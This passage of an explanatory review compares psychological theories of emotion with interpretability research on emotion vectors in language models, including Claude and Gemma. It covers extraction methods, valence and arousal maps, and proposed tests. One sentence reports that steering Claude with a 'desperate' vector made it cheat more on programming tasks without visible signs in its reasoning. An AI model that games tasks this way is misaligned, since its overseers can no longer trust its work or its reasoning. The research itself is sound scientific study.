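Ekman would probably conclude that the man was sad and lacked a word for it, since a loss like his causes sadness everywhere. Basic emotion theory is compatible with any amount of variation in words, ideals and display rules, as long as the underlying signals and causes are the same. The Trobriand results are harder for the theory to explain, because neither display rules nor a missing word explains why people there agree that a frightened face means attack. In most of the studies, people recognize happiness most consistently. Fear was among Ekman's strongest cases, but the Fore recognize it poorly when a surprised face is among the choices.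 If only one or two signals were universal, the theory would be much less interesting than if six were.

Russell's account fits the case well, since it says the man was in an unpleasant state of low arousal and attributed it to illness, where Levy would have attributed it to loss. Dimensional theory also explains why emotion vocabularies share a basic structure, and Tsai's work shows it can describe cultural differences as well as similarities. But it can't explain how the Fore told anger from fear, or why awe, amusement and triumph, which are all pleasant, appear in different settings around the world.

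According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the man had an instance of illness, because that was the concept his brain used to make sense of his body. It is the only one of the three theories that predicts cultural differences in the emotions themselves, and it would lead us to expect local concepts such as *fago*. It has more trouble explaining the agreement between cultures. Isolated people recognize pride, and the links between faces and settings are 70% preserved across the world. Gendron and colleagues expect some agreement wherever people face similar situations, since everyone has to deal with loss, threat and success. This is reasonable, but to make it testable they would have to say in advance which situations are similar enough to produce the same emotion.

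## How are emotions arranged inside language models?

Psychologists learned how people group emotions by having them sort cards, match faces to stories and rate videos. With a language model, researchers can instead compare its emotion vectors. If the vectors for fear and anxiety point almost the same way, the model represents the two concepts as similar. Researchers have mapped these vectors in Claude and in several openly available models. The maps arrange emotions very similarly by valence and less similarly by arousal, and they depend a good deal on the mapping method.

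### How researchers extract an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude's emotion vectors in four steps.

1. They had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels the emotion. They used 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, which gives 1,200 stories per word and 205,200 in all.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations at each layer from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
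3. They averaged the results for each emotion's 1,200 stories and subtracted the average across all 171 emotions. This removes whatever the stories share, such as the style of short fiction.
4. They found that the vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they ran neutral texts through the model and found the main directions along which those activations varied, taking enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector.

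If *m* is the average for one emotion, *M* the average for all of them, and *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the directions from neutral text, the vector *v* is:

*d = m − M*

*v = d − (d · p₁)p₁ − (d · p₂)p₂ − …*

Because of the subtraction in step 3, a vector describes how stories about one emotion differ from stories about the others on the list. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) in "afraid" stories, (1, 2) in "calm" stories and (3, 5) in "joyful" stories. The overall average is (3, 3), so the vectors become (2, −1) for "afraid", (−2, −1) for "calm" and (0, 2) for "joyful". Researchers compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The cosine similarity between "afraid" and "calm" is 0.75 for the original averages but −0.6 for the finished vectors. Some of the opposition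 between emotions therefore comes from the method, and a different list of words would give somewhat different vectors.

### The map in Claude

Claude's vectors for joy and excitement are similar, as are those for sadness and grief, while the vectors for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. Sofroniew and colleagues grouped the vectors using k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is closest to the centre of its own group. With ten groups, one contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and another anger, hostility and frustration. They tried several numbers of groups and reported ten because those groups were easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show how many kinds of emotion Claude distinguishes.

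They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first accounts for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%, though the axes of some of their graphs are labeled 27% and 14%. If the vectors varied equally in every possible direction, each direction would account for only about 0.6%, so these two clearly stand out. But 59% of the variation lies outside the plane they form.

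The first direction runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second from serene, reflective states to angry and playful ones. Sofroniew and colleagues checked whether these correspond to valence and arousal by comparing them with Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings, which cover 45 of the 171 words. Position on the first direction correlated with pleasure ratings at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that the first direction accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in pleasure ratings, and the second for less than half of the variation in arousal ratings.

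The match with Russell's circle is only approximate. Fear and anger almost coincide on his circle, but in Claude fear is at the unpleasant end of the first direction and anger is at the activated end of the second, which seems to put them farther apart.

The arrangement is also stable through most of the network. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair of emotions at each of 14 layers, and the pattern of similarities was much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

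### Whose emotions the vectors track

The vectors could represent the emotions of the person writing, of the character about to reply, or of someone they are discussing. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from Claude's response. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before Claude's reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply also predicted its emotional tone better than the earlier ones did (0.87 against 0.59).

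The researchers next made dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, and extracted separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the speaker was the user or Claude. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to these, but the 171 emotions were arranged similarly in both sets. The network thus seems to have at least two versions of the same arrangement, one for the current speaker and one for the other. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same result, so neither version is specific to Claude's character.

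None of these vectors tracked how a character felt throughout a conversation, so Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation that did. They wrote dialogues that began by describing a character's emotion, which the character then expressed, hid or ignored while talking about something else. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had from the model's activations while that character spoke. On dialogues not used in training, it was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for guessing.

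These scores suggested that the model tracks a character's mood even when the text doesn't show it. But on a large collection of ordinary documents, the classifier's readings were very low, and the highest were on passages with little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues. If the model does keep a lasting emotional state for a character, they think it may be in a form this kind of probe can't detect.

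Goodfire's *the shape of stories inside neural networks* recorded a model's activations at the end of each sentence in a story and found that they followed the story's rises and falls. But these activations track the plot so far, not necessarily a character's emotions, since a character can be cheerful while the plot turns against them.

### Does the same map appear in other models?

Claude's extensive training as an assistant might have shaped its emotion vectors, so Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had been pretrained but not post-trained. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories from the original instructions and followed the original steps wherever Sofroniew and colleagues had described them. Hollowell checked 300 of the stories, and 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

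The first two directions accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variation, almost the same as in Claude. They correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of pleasure and at 0.67 with their ratings of arousal. Because the comparison used only 45 words, the difference between 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 could easily be due to chance.

Sorting Gemma's vectors into ten groups gave these results, from the most pleasant group to the least:

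| Group in Gemma | Words | Closest group in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate warmth | 8 | Weak match |
| Exuberant joy | 24 | Same group, 83% overlap |
| Hopeful serenity | 16 | Weak match |
| Contemptuous vigilance | 15 | Claude puts contempt with anger |
| Guilt and self-reproach | 14 | Part of "despair and shame" |
| Low mood and depletion | 32 | Part of "despair and shame" |
| Stunned astonishment | 12 | Part of "fear and overwhelm" |
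| Hostile anger | 17 | Same group, 68% overlap |
| Weary lethargy | 4 | Weak match |
| Fear and overwhelm | 29 | Same group, 63% overlap |

The overlap between the two models' groups is the number of words in both divided by the number in either. Joy, anger and fear appear in both models, but the boundaries around them are not fixed. K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, and when Hollowell reran it from 50 different starting points, about a third of the words changed groups. "Infatuated" and "embarrassed" were among the least stable. Anger was the tightest group. On average, 95% of an anger word's ten nearest neighbours were also in that group, compared with 58% for the words about warmth. This suggests that the words form a few dense regions joined by gradual transitions, rather than ten separate groups.

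Sofroniew and colleagues had predicted that a much simpler program would show a similar structure, and Hollowell's next test largely confirmed this. A network starts by representing each token as a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. Hollowell extracted emotion vectors from the averaged embeddings of the words in the stories. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the first direction correlated with people's pleasure ratings at 0.48. But the correlation for arousal was only 0.18, compared with 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the network. Much of the map therefore comes from which words tend to appear in which stories, but the network has to compute arousal from context.

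Arousal is less stable in other ways too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* tested whether the choice of stories affects the map in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers extracted vectors from both models using both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation that each combination of model and stories reached at any layer, alongside single-layer figures for Claude and Gemma 2.

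| Model | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma 4 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma 4 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence is strong in every row. Arousal roughly doubles when the stories come from Gemma 4, whichever model processes them. Gemma 4's stories may vary more in intensity, but nobody has checked. With only nine stories per emotion, the vectors are also noisier than those from Claude's 1,200.

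The first direction also correlates with valence at different depths in the two small models. In Apertus, it is almost uncorrelated with valence for the first half of the network, and then the correlation rises sharply. In Gemma 4, the correlation is strongest in the first half and then collapses, but the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changes at that point. The network appears to keep the information about valence while something else becomes the largest difference between the vectors. A researcher who looked only at a single late layer of Gemma 4 could wrongly conclude that the model had no valence axis.

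All these vectors come from stories that a model wrote, so Hollowell also tested Gemma 2 on documents from outside the experiment. Emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of similarity, though this comparison used only the 723 documents that gave the strongest readings. The vectors located emotion only roughly within such documents. For 53% of the emotions, the highest reading fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Sixteen fear-related vectors also had their highest readings on many of the same passages, so the map's distinctions between "frightened" and "unnerved" largely disappeared in practice.

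### A circle or a V?

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed emotion vectors from Reddit comments instead of stories. They used the GoEmotions dataset, in which people had labelled comments with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They did this in three open models, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

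In Llama, the first direction correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single direction correlated with arousal at more than 0.54. The researchers therefore asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal from −1 to 1, then fitted a combination of principal components to those ratings. For Llama, the correlations rose to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Using people's ratings instead of the model's own raised the arousal correlation further, to 0.95.

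The 27 emotions formed a rough ring when plotted on these two axes, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. The emotions' distances from the centre varied by about a quarter of the average distance in Llama and by more than a third in Qwen3-14B.

Fitting several components to only 27 ratings can produce a good match by luck, so Sun and colleagues' next test is more informative. They measured where 44,728 English words fell on Llama's axes and compared the positions with people's ratings. The best correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They point out that a word on its own lacks the context that makes it exciting or calm, which fits Hollowell's finding that arousal is nearly absent from the embeddings. But the result also means that their arousal axis works much less well outside the emotions used to construct it.

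Hollowell found arousal on a single direction, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' result. The difference comes mostly from the number of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second direction and arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43. When Hollowell fitted a combination of directions, as Sun and colleagues had, the correlation rose to 0.89. Information about arousal is therefore present in both cases, but whether it forms its own axis depends on which emotions researchers include. Hollowell counts the valence result as replicated but not the arousal result, because of this dependence and because arousal appears only in the later layers.

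Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a different shape. They also used GoEmotions, but they asked the models to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations from correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then mapped the emotions in two dimensions with multidimensional scaling, the method Russell had used with his students' cards.

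In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, emotions were arranged roughly in a V, with neutral comments at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. This arrangement resembled people's valence and arousal ratings more than chance would predict at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The same shape appeared in LLaMA-3-70B, a much larger model trained as an assistant. Some psychologists also prefer a V to a circle for describing human emotions, because very pleasant and very unpleasant things both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones.

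The treatment of neutral text may explain part of the disagreement. Choi and Weber plotted neutral comments, which form the point of the V. Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral average from every emotion, so only the origin marks neutral on their map. Hollowell found a weak version of the V in Gemma 2, where strongly pleasant or unpleasant words were slightly more likely to lie on the activated side (a correlation of 0.24).

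A V is bent, which is a problem for emotion vectors because they are straight directions. Choi and Weber measured the bend by comparing the straight-line distance between two emotions with the distance along a path through the emotions in between. For most pairs in Gemma, the path was 1 to 1.8 times as long as the straight line. Accounting for the bend made a clear difference when they reduced the map to one dimension, but hardly any with two or more. They concluded that the space is only slightly curved and that straight directions describe it well enough for most purposes.

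Choi and Weber also found that the variation was spread over about 17 dimensions in Gemma and 9 to 14 in Mistral. These high counts are weaker evidence against a two-dimensional account than they seem, because the measure of distance contributes to them. Gemma's classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on average, so nearly every pair of emotions came out almost equally far apart. Twenty equally distant points need 19 dimensions, whichever emotions they represent. Choi and Weber do report that their main findings held when they measured distance by cosine similarity instead.

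### Separate emotions and mixtures

Averaging thousands of texts into one vector per emotion word shows how emotions relate to one another, but not whether a model processes them separately. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a network that produce each emotion. They gave 480 descriptions of everyday events, none containing an emotion word, to the small model LLaMA-3.2-3B and told it to reply to each one in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust.

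At first the activations for the six instructions were identical, because the inputs all ended in the same token. They began to separate at layer 9 of 28 and formed six clusters by layer 12. Anger lay near disgust, and sadness near fear, while happiness and surprise stood apart. Valence and arousal alone would not produce this arrangement, because fear is close to anger on Russell's circle and sadness is far from both.

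Wang and colleagues then ranked neurons (individual units within a layer) and attention heads (which carry information from one token to another) by how strongly they pushed the activations towards each emotion's vector. Removing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the reading for an emotion, whereas removing random neurons made almost no difference. Different emotions shared about 6% of their neurons on average, but about 45% of their attention heads. The network therefore seems to pass emotional information along shared routes and use separate neurons to specify the emotion.

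This is the clearest evidence that models treat emotions as distinct, but the experiment favoured that result. The researchers told the model to produce one of six emotions and never a mixture such as nostalgia, which is partly pleasant and partly sad. Instructions to reply formally, in rhyme or as a pirate would probably have produced separate clusters too. So neither the six clusters nor the ten groups in Claude show how many emotions a model has.

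In an experiment by Du and colleagues, two models picked the odd one out from sets of three short videos instead of labelling each video, so the results concern the models' choices, not their activations. Llama-3.1, which handles only text, read descriptions of the videos and made 5.5 million choices. Qwen2-VL, which also handles images, saw the videos and made 7.1 million. Each total covers less than half a per cent of the 1.7 billion possible sets of three.

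A program used the choices to give each video 30 scores, so that the two videos a model kept together had similar scores. The scores predicted choices that the program had not used, and for the model that saw the videos, they accounted for up to 92% of the variation that any method could explain. To interpret the scores, Du and colleagues compared them with the category and scale ratings that Cowen and Keltner had collected for the same videos.

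Most components matched a category. Both models had one for adoration, with high scores for cute animals, and one for triumph, with high scores for victories. But 15 of the text model's components and 13 of the video model's combined a category with a scale. For example, one of the text model's components linked car crashes both to horror and to a low score on a scale called "upswing". One of the video model's components correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear together. Across all the videos, the groups blended into one another, with valence falling gradually from amusement to fear.

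This is close to what semantic space theory describes, but the evidence for categories is less clear-cut than the evidence for Claude's valence axis, because the threshold for a match was low. Du and colleagues counted a component as interpretable if it correlated with any of the 48 ratings at more than 0.1. The models' scores also predicted a video's category less reliably than human ratings did. A simple classifier that could name three categories included the right one about 70% of the time when it used the models' scores and 99% of the time when it used people's category ratings.

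Access to images helped the video model separate romance from sexual desire and recognize anxiety in clips of extreme sports, which the text model did not do. The video model's scores also matched the brain activity of five people watching the videos better than scores from people's own ratings did. Du and colleagues see this as a sign that rating scales distort what people feel. However, the researchers simulated the human odd-one-out choices from those ratings, while the model did the task itself, which may have given it an advantage.

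The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 4 December 2026 adds a direct comparison between people and models. According to Zhao Guangli's *硅基生命？* (2026) ("Silicon-based Life?"), in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, 100 volunteers did the same task and made about 30,000 valid choices, which the team compared with those of 17 models. Zhao describes the result for the brain more cautiously, as equal to or better than human ratings in areas that people use to understand others. The match remained after the researchers controlled for what the videos looked like, how much movement they contained and their general meaning.

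### Pain, fear and unpleasantness

These maps include only states that people write about as feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent states such as hunger, tiredness and physical discomfort. Physical pain is a useful test of how far the emotion map extends. Pain is unpleasant and often frightening, so its direction might lie near fear on the unpleasant side of the map.

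In September 2026, Berg and colleagues reported that 25 open models each have a direction for pain that lies nearly at right angles to the directions for fear and negative valence. A pain probe's readings would therefore be almost independent of a fear probe's.

Right angles are common in such large spaces. Two random directions in Gemma 2's 4,608-dimensional activations typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.015 of zero. But it is unclear why pain isn't tilted towards unpleasantness, as sadness and fear are. One possibility is that models learn about pain largely from medical and practical writing, where people describe it without much emotion. Another is that pain and unpleasantness are related in a way that the angle between their directions doesn't capture. Claude's vectors for the current speaker's emotions are also nearly at right angles to its vectors for the other person's,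 even though both sets represent the same 171 emotions in much the same arrangement.

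## Can a model's emotion vectors show which theory it matches?

Studies of how language models represent emotion give some support to each theory. Claude has an axis from fear to joy, which fits dimensional theories. LLaMA has six clusters, which fit Ekman's theory of basic emotions, and Gemma has groups that shade into one another, which fit semantic space theory. The models may differ less than these results suggest, because researchers measure them in different ways, and each method is better at finding some kinds of structure than others.

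### What each measure can find

The most common test of a structural match, used by Sofroniew and colleagues, correlates emotions' positions on the principal components with people's ratings. This test suits dimensional theory because the analysis emphasises a few directions and the ratings usually cover only valence and arousal. A model could fit well whether or not it also represents fear and anger as separate emotions.

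Sun and colleagues instead fitted a combination of components to the ratings. They gave each component a weight *β* and chose the weights that made this sum as small as possible:

*sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ × sum of β²*

The *λ* term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder to fit the ratings by chance. The method can find arousal even when it is spread over several components. But the researchers acknowledge that its directions agree with the ratings by construction. A high correlation therefore shows that arousal can be read from the vectors, but it doesn't show that arousal is one of the main ways they differ.

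A table of pairwise similarities between emotion vectors doesn't favour any theory in advance. For 171 emotions, the table contains 14,535 similarities, which researchers can compare with those a theory predicts. Dimensional theory predicts that similarity depends on distance in the plane of valence and arousal, while a simple version of basic emotion theory predicts a few tight families with gaps between them. Skerry and Saxe compared rival tables in this way using brain scans. With language models, researchers have mostly compared one model's table with another's. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) found that the tables of six Gemma 2 models agreed at more than 0.99. The models share an arrangement, but that doesn't show which theory describes it.

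Classifiers suit theories of separate emotions because a classifier's labels are categories. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* used classifiers on brain scans to look for emotion signatures spread over many regions. But researchers choose the labels. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches* tested how much this matters, using scans of 16 people who were imagining happy, sad and frightening scenes. A classifier trained on the labels was right 46% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When a program grouped the scans without labels, its groups did not match the three emotions. The researchers found similar mismatches in bodily measurements from daily life and in ratings of videos.

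A classifier's success also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) scored tweets on eight emotion vectors in two small Qwen models. A classifier given only those scores could tell positive tweets from negative ones with about 90% accuracy. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the activations and had the models judge the tweets themselves. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in the other beyond the loss from removing random directions, matched for the size of the change. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and could have been due to chance. Much of the information a classifier can read from these models evidently has little effect on their own judgements.

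### One set of vectors, two confirmed theories

The same vectors can support two theories. Suppose, for example, that a model has vectors for six emotions, and that these vectors differ along three axes: valence, arousal and a third with no obvious name.

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anger | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sadness | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Excitement | 2 | 2 | 0 |
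| Joy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Each column averages zero and no two columns are correlated, so a principal component analysis gives these three axes. An axis's share of the variation is the sum of the squares in its column divided by the total for all three columns. The sums are 24 for valence, 14 for arousal and 2 for the third axis, so the shares are 60%, 35% and 5%.

A dimensional theorist can report that two dimensions explain 95% of the variation, compared with 41% in Claude. The similarity table also appears to support a dimensional theory, since across the 15 pairs of emotions, distances measured in all three dimensions correlate at 0.95 with distances on the plane of valence and arousal.

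A follower of Ekman can look instead at fear and anger, which have the same valence and arousal but lie on opposite sides of zero on the third axis. If every story about an emotion lies within half a unit of that emotion's vector, a classifier can separate fear stories from anger stories without error by checking whether the third coordinate is positive (fear) or negative (anger), even though the third axis accounts for only 5% of the variation.

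Both reports are accurate. An axis's share of the variation depends on how widely the emotions spread along it, but a classifier only needs the gap between two emotions to be wider than the scatter within each. If we multiplied every valence number by ten, the third axis's share would fall below 0.1%, and the classifier would work just as well. Keeping only the two largest components would lose the difference between wanting to run and wanting to fight.

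Something similar happens in real models. In Gemma 2 models not trained as assistants, Hollowell found that the largest component's share fell from 31.6% in the smallest model to 26.7% in the largest, but a simple classifier picked the right emotion out of 171 about equally well at every size. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) instead trained language models to arrange emotions in a circle. The circle was easier to interpret and held up better when compressed into fewer dimensions, but the models became worse at telling closely related emotions apart.

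Researchers have also tried to infer a theory from how many neurons carry emotion. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, scored each neuron in LLaMA 3.1 on how well it distinguished one emotion from the others. They found emotional content spread across many neurons that each serve several purposes, and took this to support a "constructionist-style interpretation". But in a smaller LLaMA model, Wang and colleagues could sharply reduce the measured level of an emotion by removing two to four neurons in each layer, and a basic emotion theorist could just as easily cite that result as support.

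Widespread coding doesn't count against Ekman's theory, because the signatures he proposes could involve many brain regions. Reichman and colleagues found that the average direction for an emotion was much the same in eight sets of human-written text in several languages, with cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94. That looks more like the shared signature Ekman proposes than the variable instances Barrett describes, although averages are a poor test of how much instances vary.

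### What an average hides

The vector for fear in the invented example is an average over many stories. Suppose half of them are about panic, such as someone running from an attacker, and lie at (−2, 3, 1). The other half are about quiet dread, such as someone waiting for a medical result, and lie at (−2, −1, 1). Their average is (−2, 1, 1), as before, but no story lies there. Panic stories are 4 units from dread stories, and every story is 2 units from the average, the same distance as between the averages for fear and anger.

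The principal components, the correlations with ratings and the similarity table would not reveal this if researchers calculated them from the averages, because all three would stay the same. A classifier that sorts individual stories into fear and anger would still be right every time, because both kinds of fear have a third number of 1. The only sign would be a rise in arousal's share of the variation among individual stories, from 35% to 41%.

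A more reliable average still doesn't show how much the stories differ. If researchers drew 1,200 new stories at random from the two kinds, the average arousal would typically differ from 1 by only about 0.06, although every story is at least 2 units from 1. Hollowell did a similar check, resampling the 1,200 stories for each emotion a thousand times, and the similarity tables barely changed. The averages are therefore precise, but the stories behind each one could be nearly identical or very different.

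Barrett's constructionist theory predicts that instances of fear vary with the situation and the person's goals. One averaged vector per word can't test this, because the average could be the same whether the fear stories all lay at one point or were scattered, with little in common besides the label. Finding variation wouldn't settle which theory the model matches either, because Ekman could call whatever the instances share the core of an emotion family. In the example, panic and dread still share their valence and their position on the third axis.

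### How much comes from the words alone

A structural match means less if a program that only looks up words produces the same structure. Sofroniew and colleagues expected such a program to do so, so they treated the arrangement of Claude's vectors as a check that the vectors captured emotional meaning at all.

Hollowell found that a similarity table made from Gemma 2 27B's embeddings, before any layer of the network runs, agreed at 0.88 with the table from the layer two-thirds of the way through. When Hollowell later tested six Gemma 2 models, the embeddings again matched people's valence ratings moderately (0.48 to 0.51) and their arousal ratings hardly at all (0.12 to 0.18). In the smaller models, the match with valence appeared only after Hollowell removed the main directions found in neutral text.

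In two other tests by Hollowell, baselines did at least as well as the models' emotion vectors. In the first, Hollowell rotated and rescaled one model's vectors to fit another's, using four-fifths of the emotions, and then used the same rotation to predict where the rest would fall. Across 15 pairs of models, all but one of the predictions landed nearest the correct emotion's vector. The embeddings passed the same test with no failures. In the second, Hollowell split the story topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half with the same emotion in the other. Comparing the words used in the stories, even without the names of the emotions, matched them correctly about 88% of the time, which was as good as the models' vectors.

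The match with valence is therefore weak evidence about how a model processes emotion. Arousal is a better candidate because its correlation rises to between 0.36 and 0.67 deeper in the six networks, but the strength of that correlation depends on the emotions, stories and layers researchers choose.

The baseline also weakens any inference from models to people. Russell's maps came from English speakers' judgements about English words, and language models learn from text that people wrote with those words. If the two agree, people write about emotions roughly as they rate them, but the agreement isn't independent evidence that human emotions lie on two dimensions. Similarly, six distinct clusters in a model couldn't show that evolution gave people six emotions, since the model would have learned those clusters from human writing.

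### An emotion or a learned concept?

Some psychologists doubt that emotion vectors reveal much about emotion, however they are arranged. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the two main functions of emotions are to interpret situations according to context and to reorganize how a person processes information. They don't object that a model lacks a face, a racing heart or consciousness, and they point out that a frightened group can narrow its attention to a threat and decide faster without a body of its own.

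They give Claude partial credit for interpretation, because its vectors respond to the meaning of a situation somewhat as a person's appraisals do. But they think the human evidence counts against treating each vector as a distinct emotional state. The meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues suggests that fear in people takes different forms in different brains and situations, so a consistent fear vector seems to them more like a learned concept of fear than like fear itself.

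They are right that the vectors are concepts, which is also how Anthropic describes them. Their argument from consistency is weaker. Averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion however much the stories differ, just as averaging many angry people's heart rates produces one figure for anger, so it can't show that Claude represents fear the same way each time. Barrett would also reject the idea that a concept can't be part of an emotion. She means concepts assembled for the situation, so a fixed vector doesn't qualify, but the activations in a particular conversation might come closer.

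Goldenberg and Gross also object that emotion vectors don't reorganize processing. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions about threats and lasts long enough to shape a whole episode. Claude performs the same sequence of computations on every token, and in their view a vector changes its output only as any other feature of the context would. Sun and colleagues offer some support for this with their finding that, on one benchmark, steering Llama toward lower arousal raised its refusal rate from 20% to 86%. They suggest that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the valence–arousal plane from words typical of agreement, so steering directly makes some words more likely. If so, the model could refuse more often without being in anything like a calm state.

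The results from Claude are harder to explain as a change of vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely. The "blissful" vector might have made the activity seem more attractive without putting Claude in a different state, but either way it changed Claude's choices, not just its tone. When the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more on programming tasks, its reasoning showed no visible signs of emotion.

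Whether the vectors reorganize attention is an open question. The network's layers run in a fixed order, so no computation speeds up. But an emotion vector could redirect attention, the mechanism that controls how much the network draws on each earlier token, because attention depends on the activations. Goldenberg and Gross state that attention doesn't narrow, but Anthropic's experiments didn't measure whether it does.

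There is also limited evidence that emotion representations persist. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two messages about a couple's anniversary party that differed only in whether the marriage had been "hard" or "good" lately. Activity in the later layers still differed during the identical words about the party, and the "happy" reading just before the reply was much higher in the "good" version. The researchers argue that persistent activity may be the wrong test for a network that can retrieve information from earlier text when needed. That is reasonable for explaining behaviour, but it gives up persistence, one of the features psychologists use to tell an emotion from a passing thought.

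Anthropic claims less than the critique implies, because its researchers allow that the mechanisms behind "functional emotions" may differ greatly from human ones. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a similar position. It describes a limited but genuine form of functional emotional organization, which it distinguishes from having an emotional character.

Anthropic also doesn't tie its findings to dimensional theory alone. Its researchers say the way Claude learned its emotion concepts from culture and language is "reminiscent in some respects" of the theory of constructed emotion. This comparison is about where the concepts came from, not how the vectors are arranged. A language model learns all its concepts from text, so the comparison would hold even if Claude had learned exactly Ekman's six emotions. The comparison also leaves out the regulation of a body, which Barrett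 considers essential to emotion.

### Experiments that could tell the theories apart

To tell the theories apart, researchers need tests for which the theories predict different results. Individual situations are a better starting point than averages. Researchers could write stories in which characters feel either fear or anger in very different settings, such as a dark street and a job appraisal. They could also steer a model with a vector that has only fear's valence and arousal. In the invented example, that vector is (−2, 1, 0), halfway between fear and anger.

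| Test | Basic emotion theory | Strict dimensional theory | Theory of constructed emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare fear and anger across settings | Fear on the street and fear at work share a pattern that anger lacks | Fear and anger differ only as far as their valence and arousal do | Fear on the street may resemble anger on the street more than fear at work |
| Steer with valence and arousal alone | Behaviour is typical of neither emotion | Behaviour is the same as with the full fear vector | Behaviour depends on the setting |
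| Steer with the full fear vector in many settings | Behaviour serves escape or protection everywhere | Any vector with the same valence and arousal works as well | Fear leads to different actions in different settings |

The predictions for dimensional theory assume a strict version, in which emotion consists only of valence and arousal. Steering results that contradicted this version would not count against Russell's own view, since he regards core affect as only one ingredient of emotion. The constructionist predictions are less definite than the others, so researchers would have to decide in advance which settings count as similar.

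Stories set on a street share words about streets, so their activations will be similar for reasons unrelated to emotion. Researchers could subtract the activations for a neutral story in the same setting, then check whether the result still exceeds what embeddings and simple word counts produce. The steering tests also need controls, such as random vectors of the same size and vectors for concepts unrelated to emotion. If a vector for formal writing changed a model's choices as much as the one for fear, the fear vector's effect would be weak evidence about emotion.

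Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a model has emotions if its emotion representations caused lasting changes across several parts of its processing. To test this, researchers could add the "afraid" vector while a model reads the first part of a long document, remove it, and then measure whether the model draws more heavily on passages about threats, changes how long it reasons before deciding, and makes more cautious choices in an unrelated task. A positive result would support the claim that the model has something like an emotion. It wouldn't show whether Ekman's or Barrett's theory fits the model better, because both expect fear to change what a person notices and does.

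## Do language models show the variety found in human emotion?

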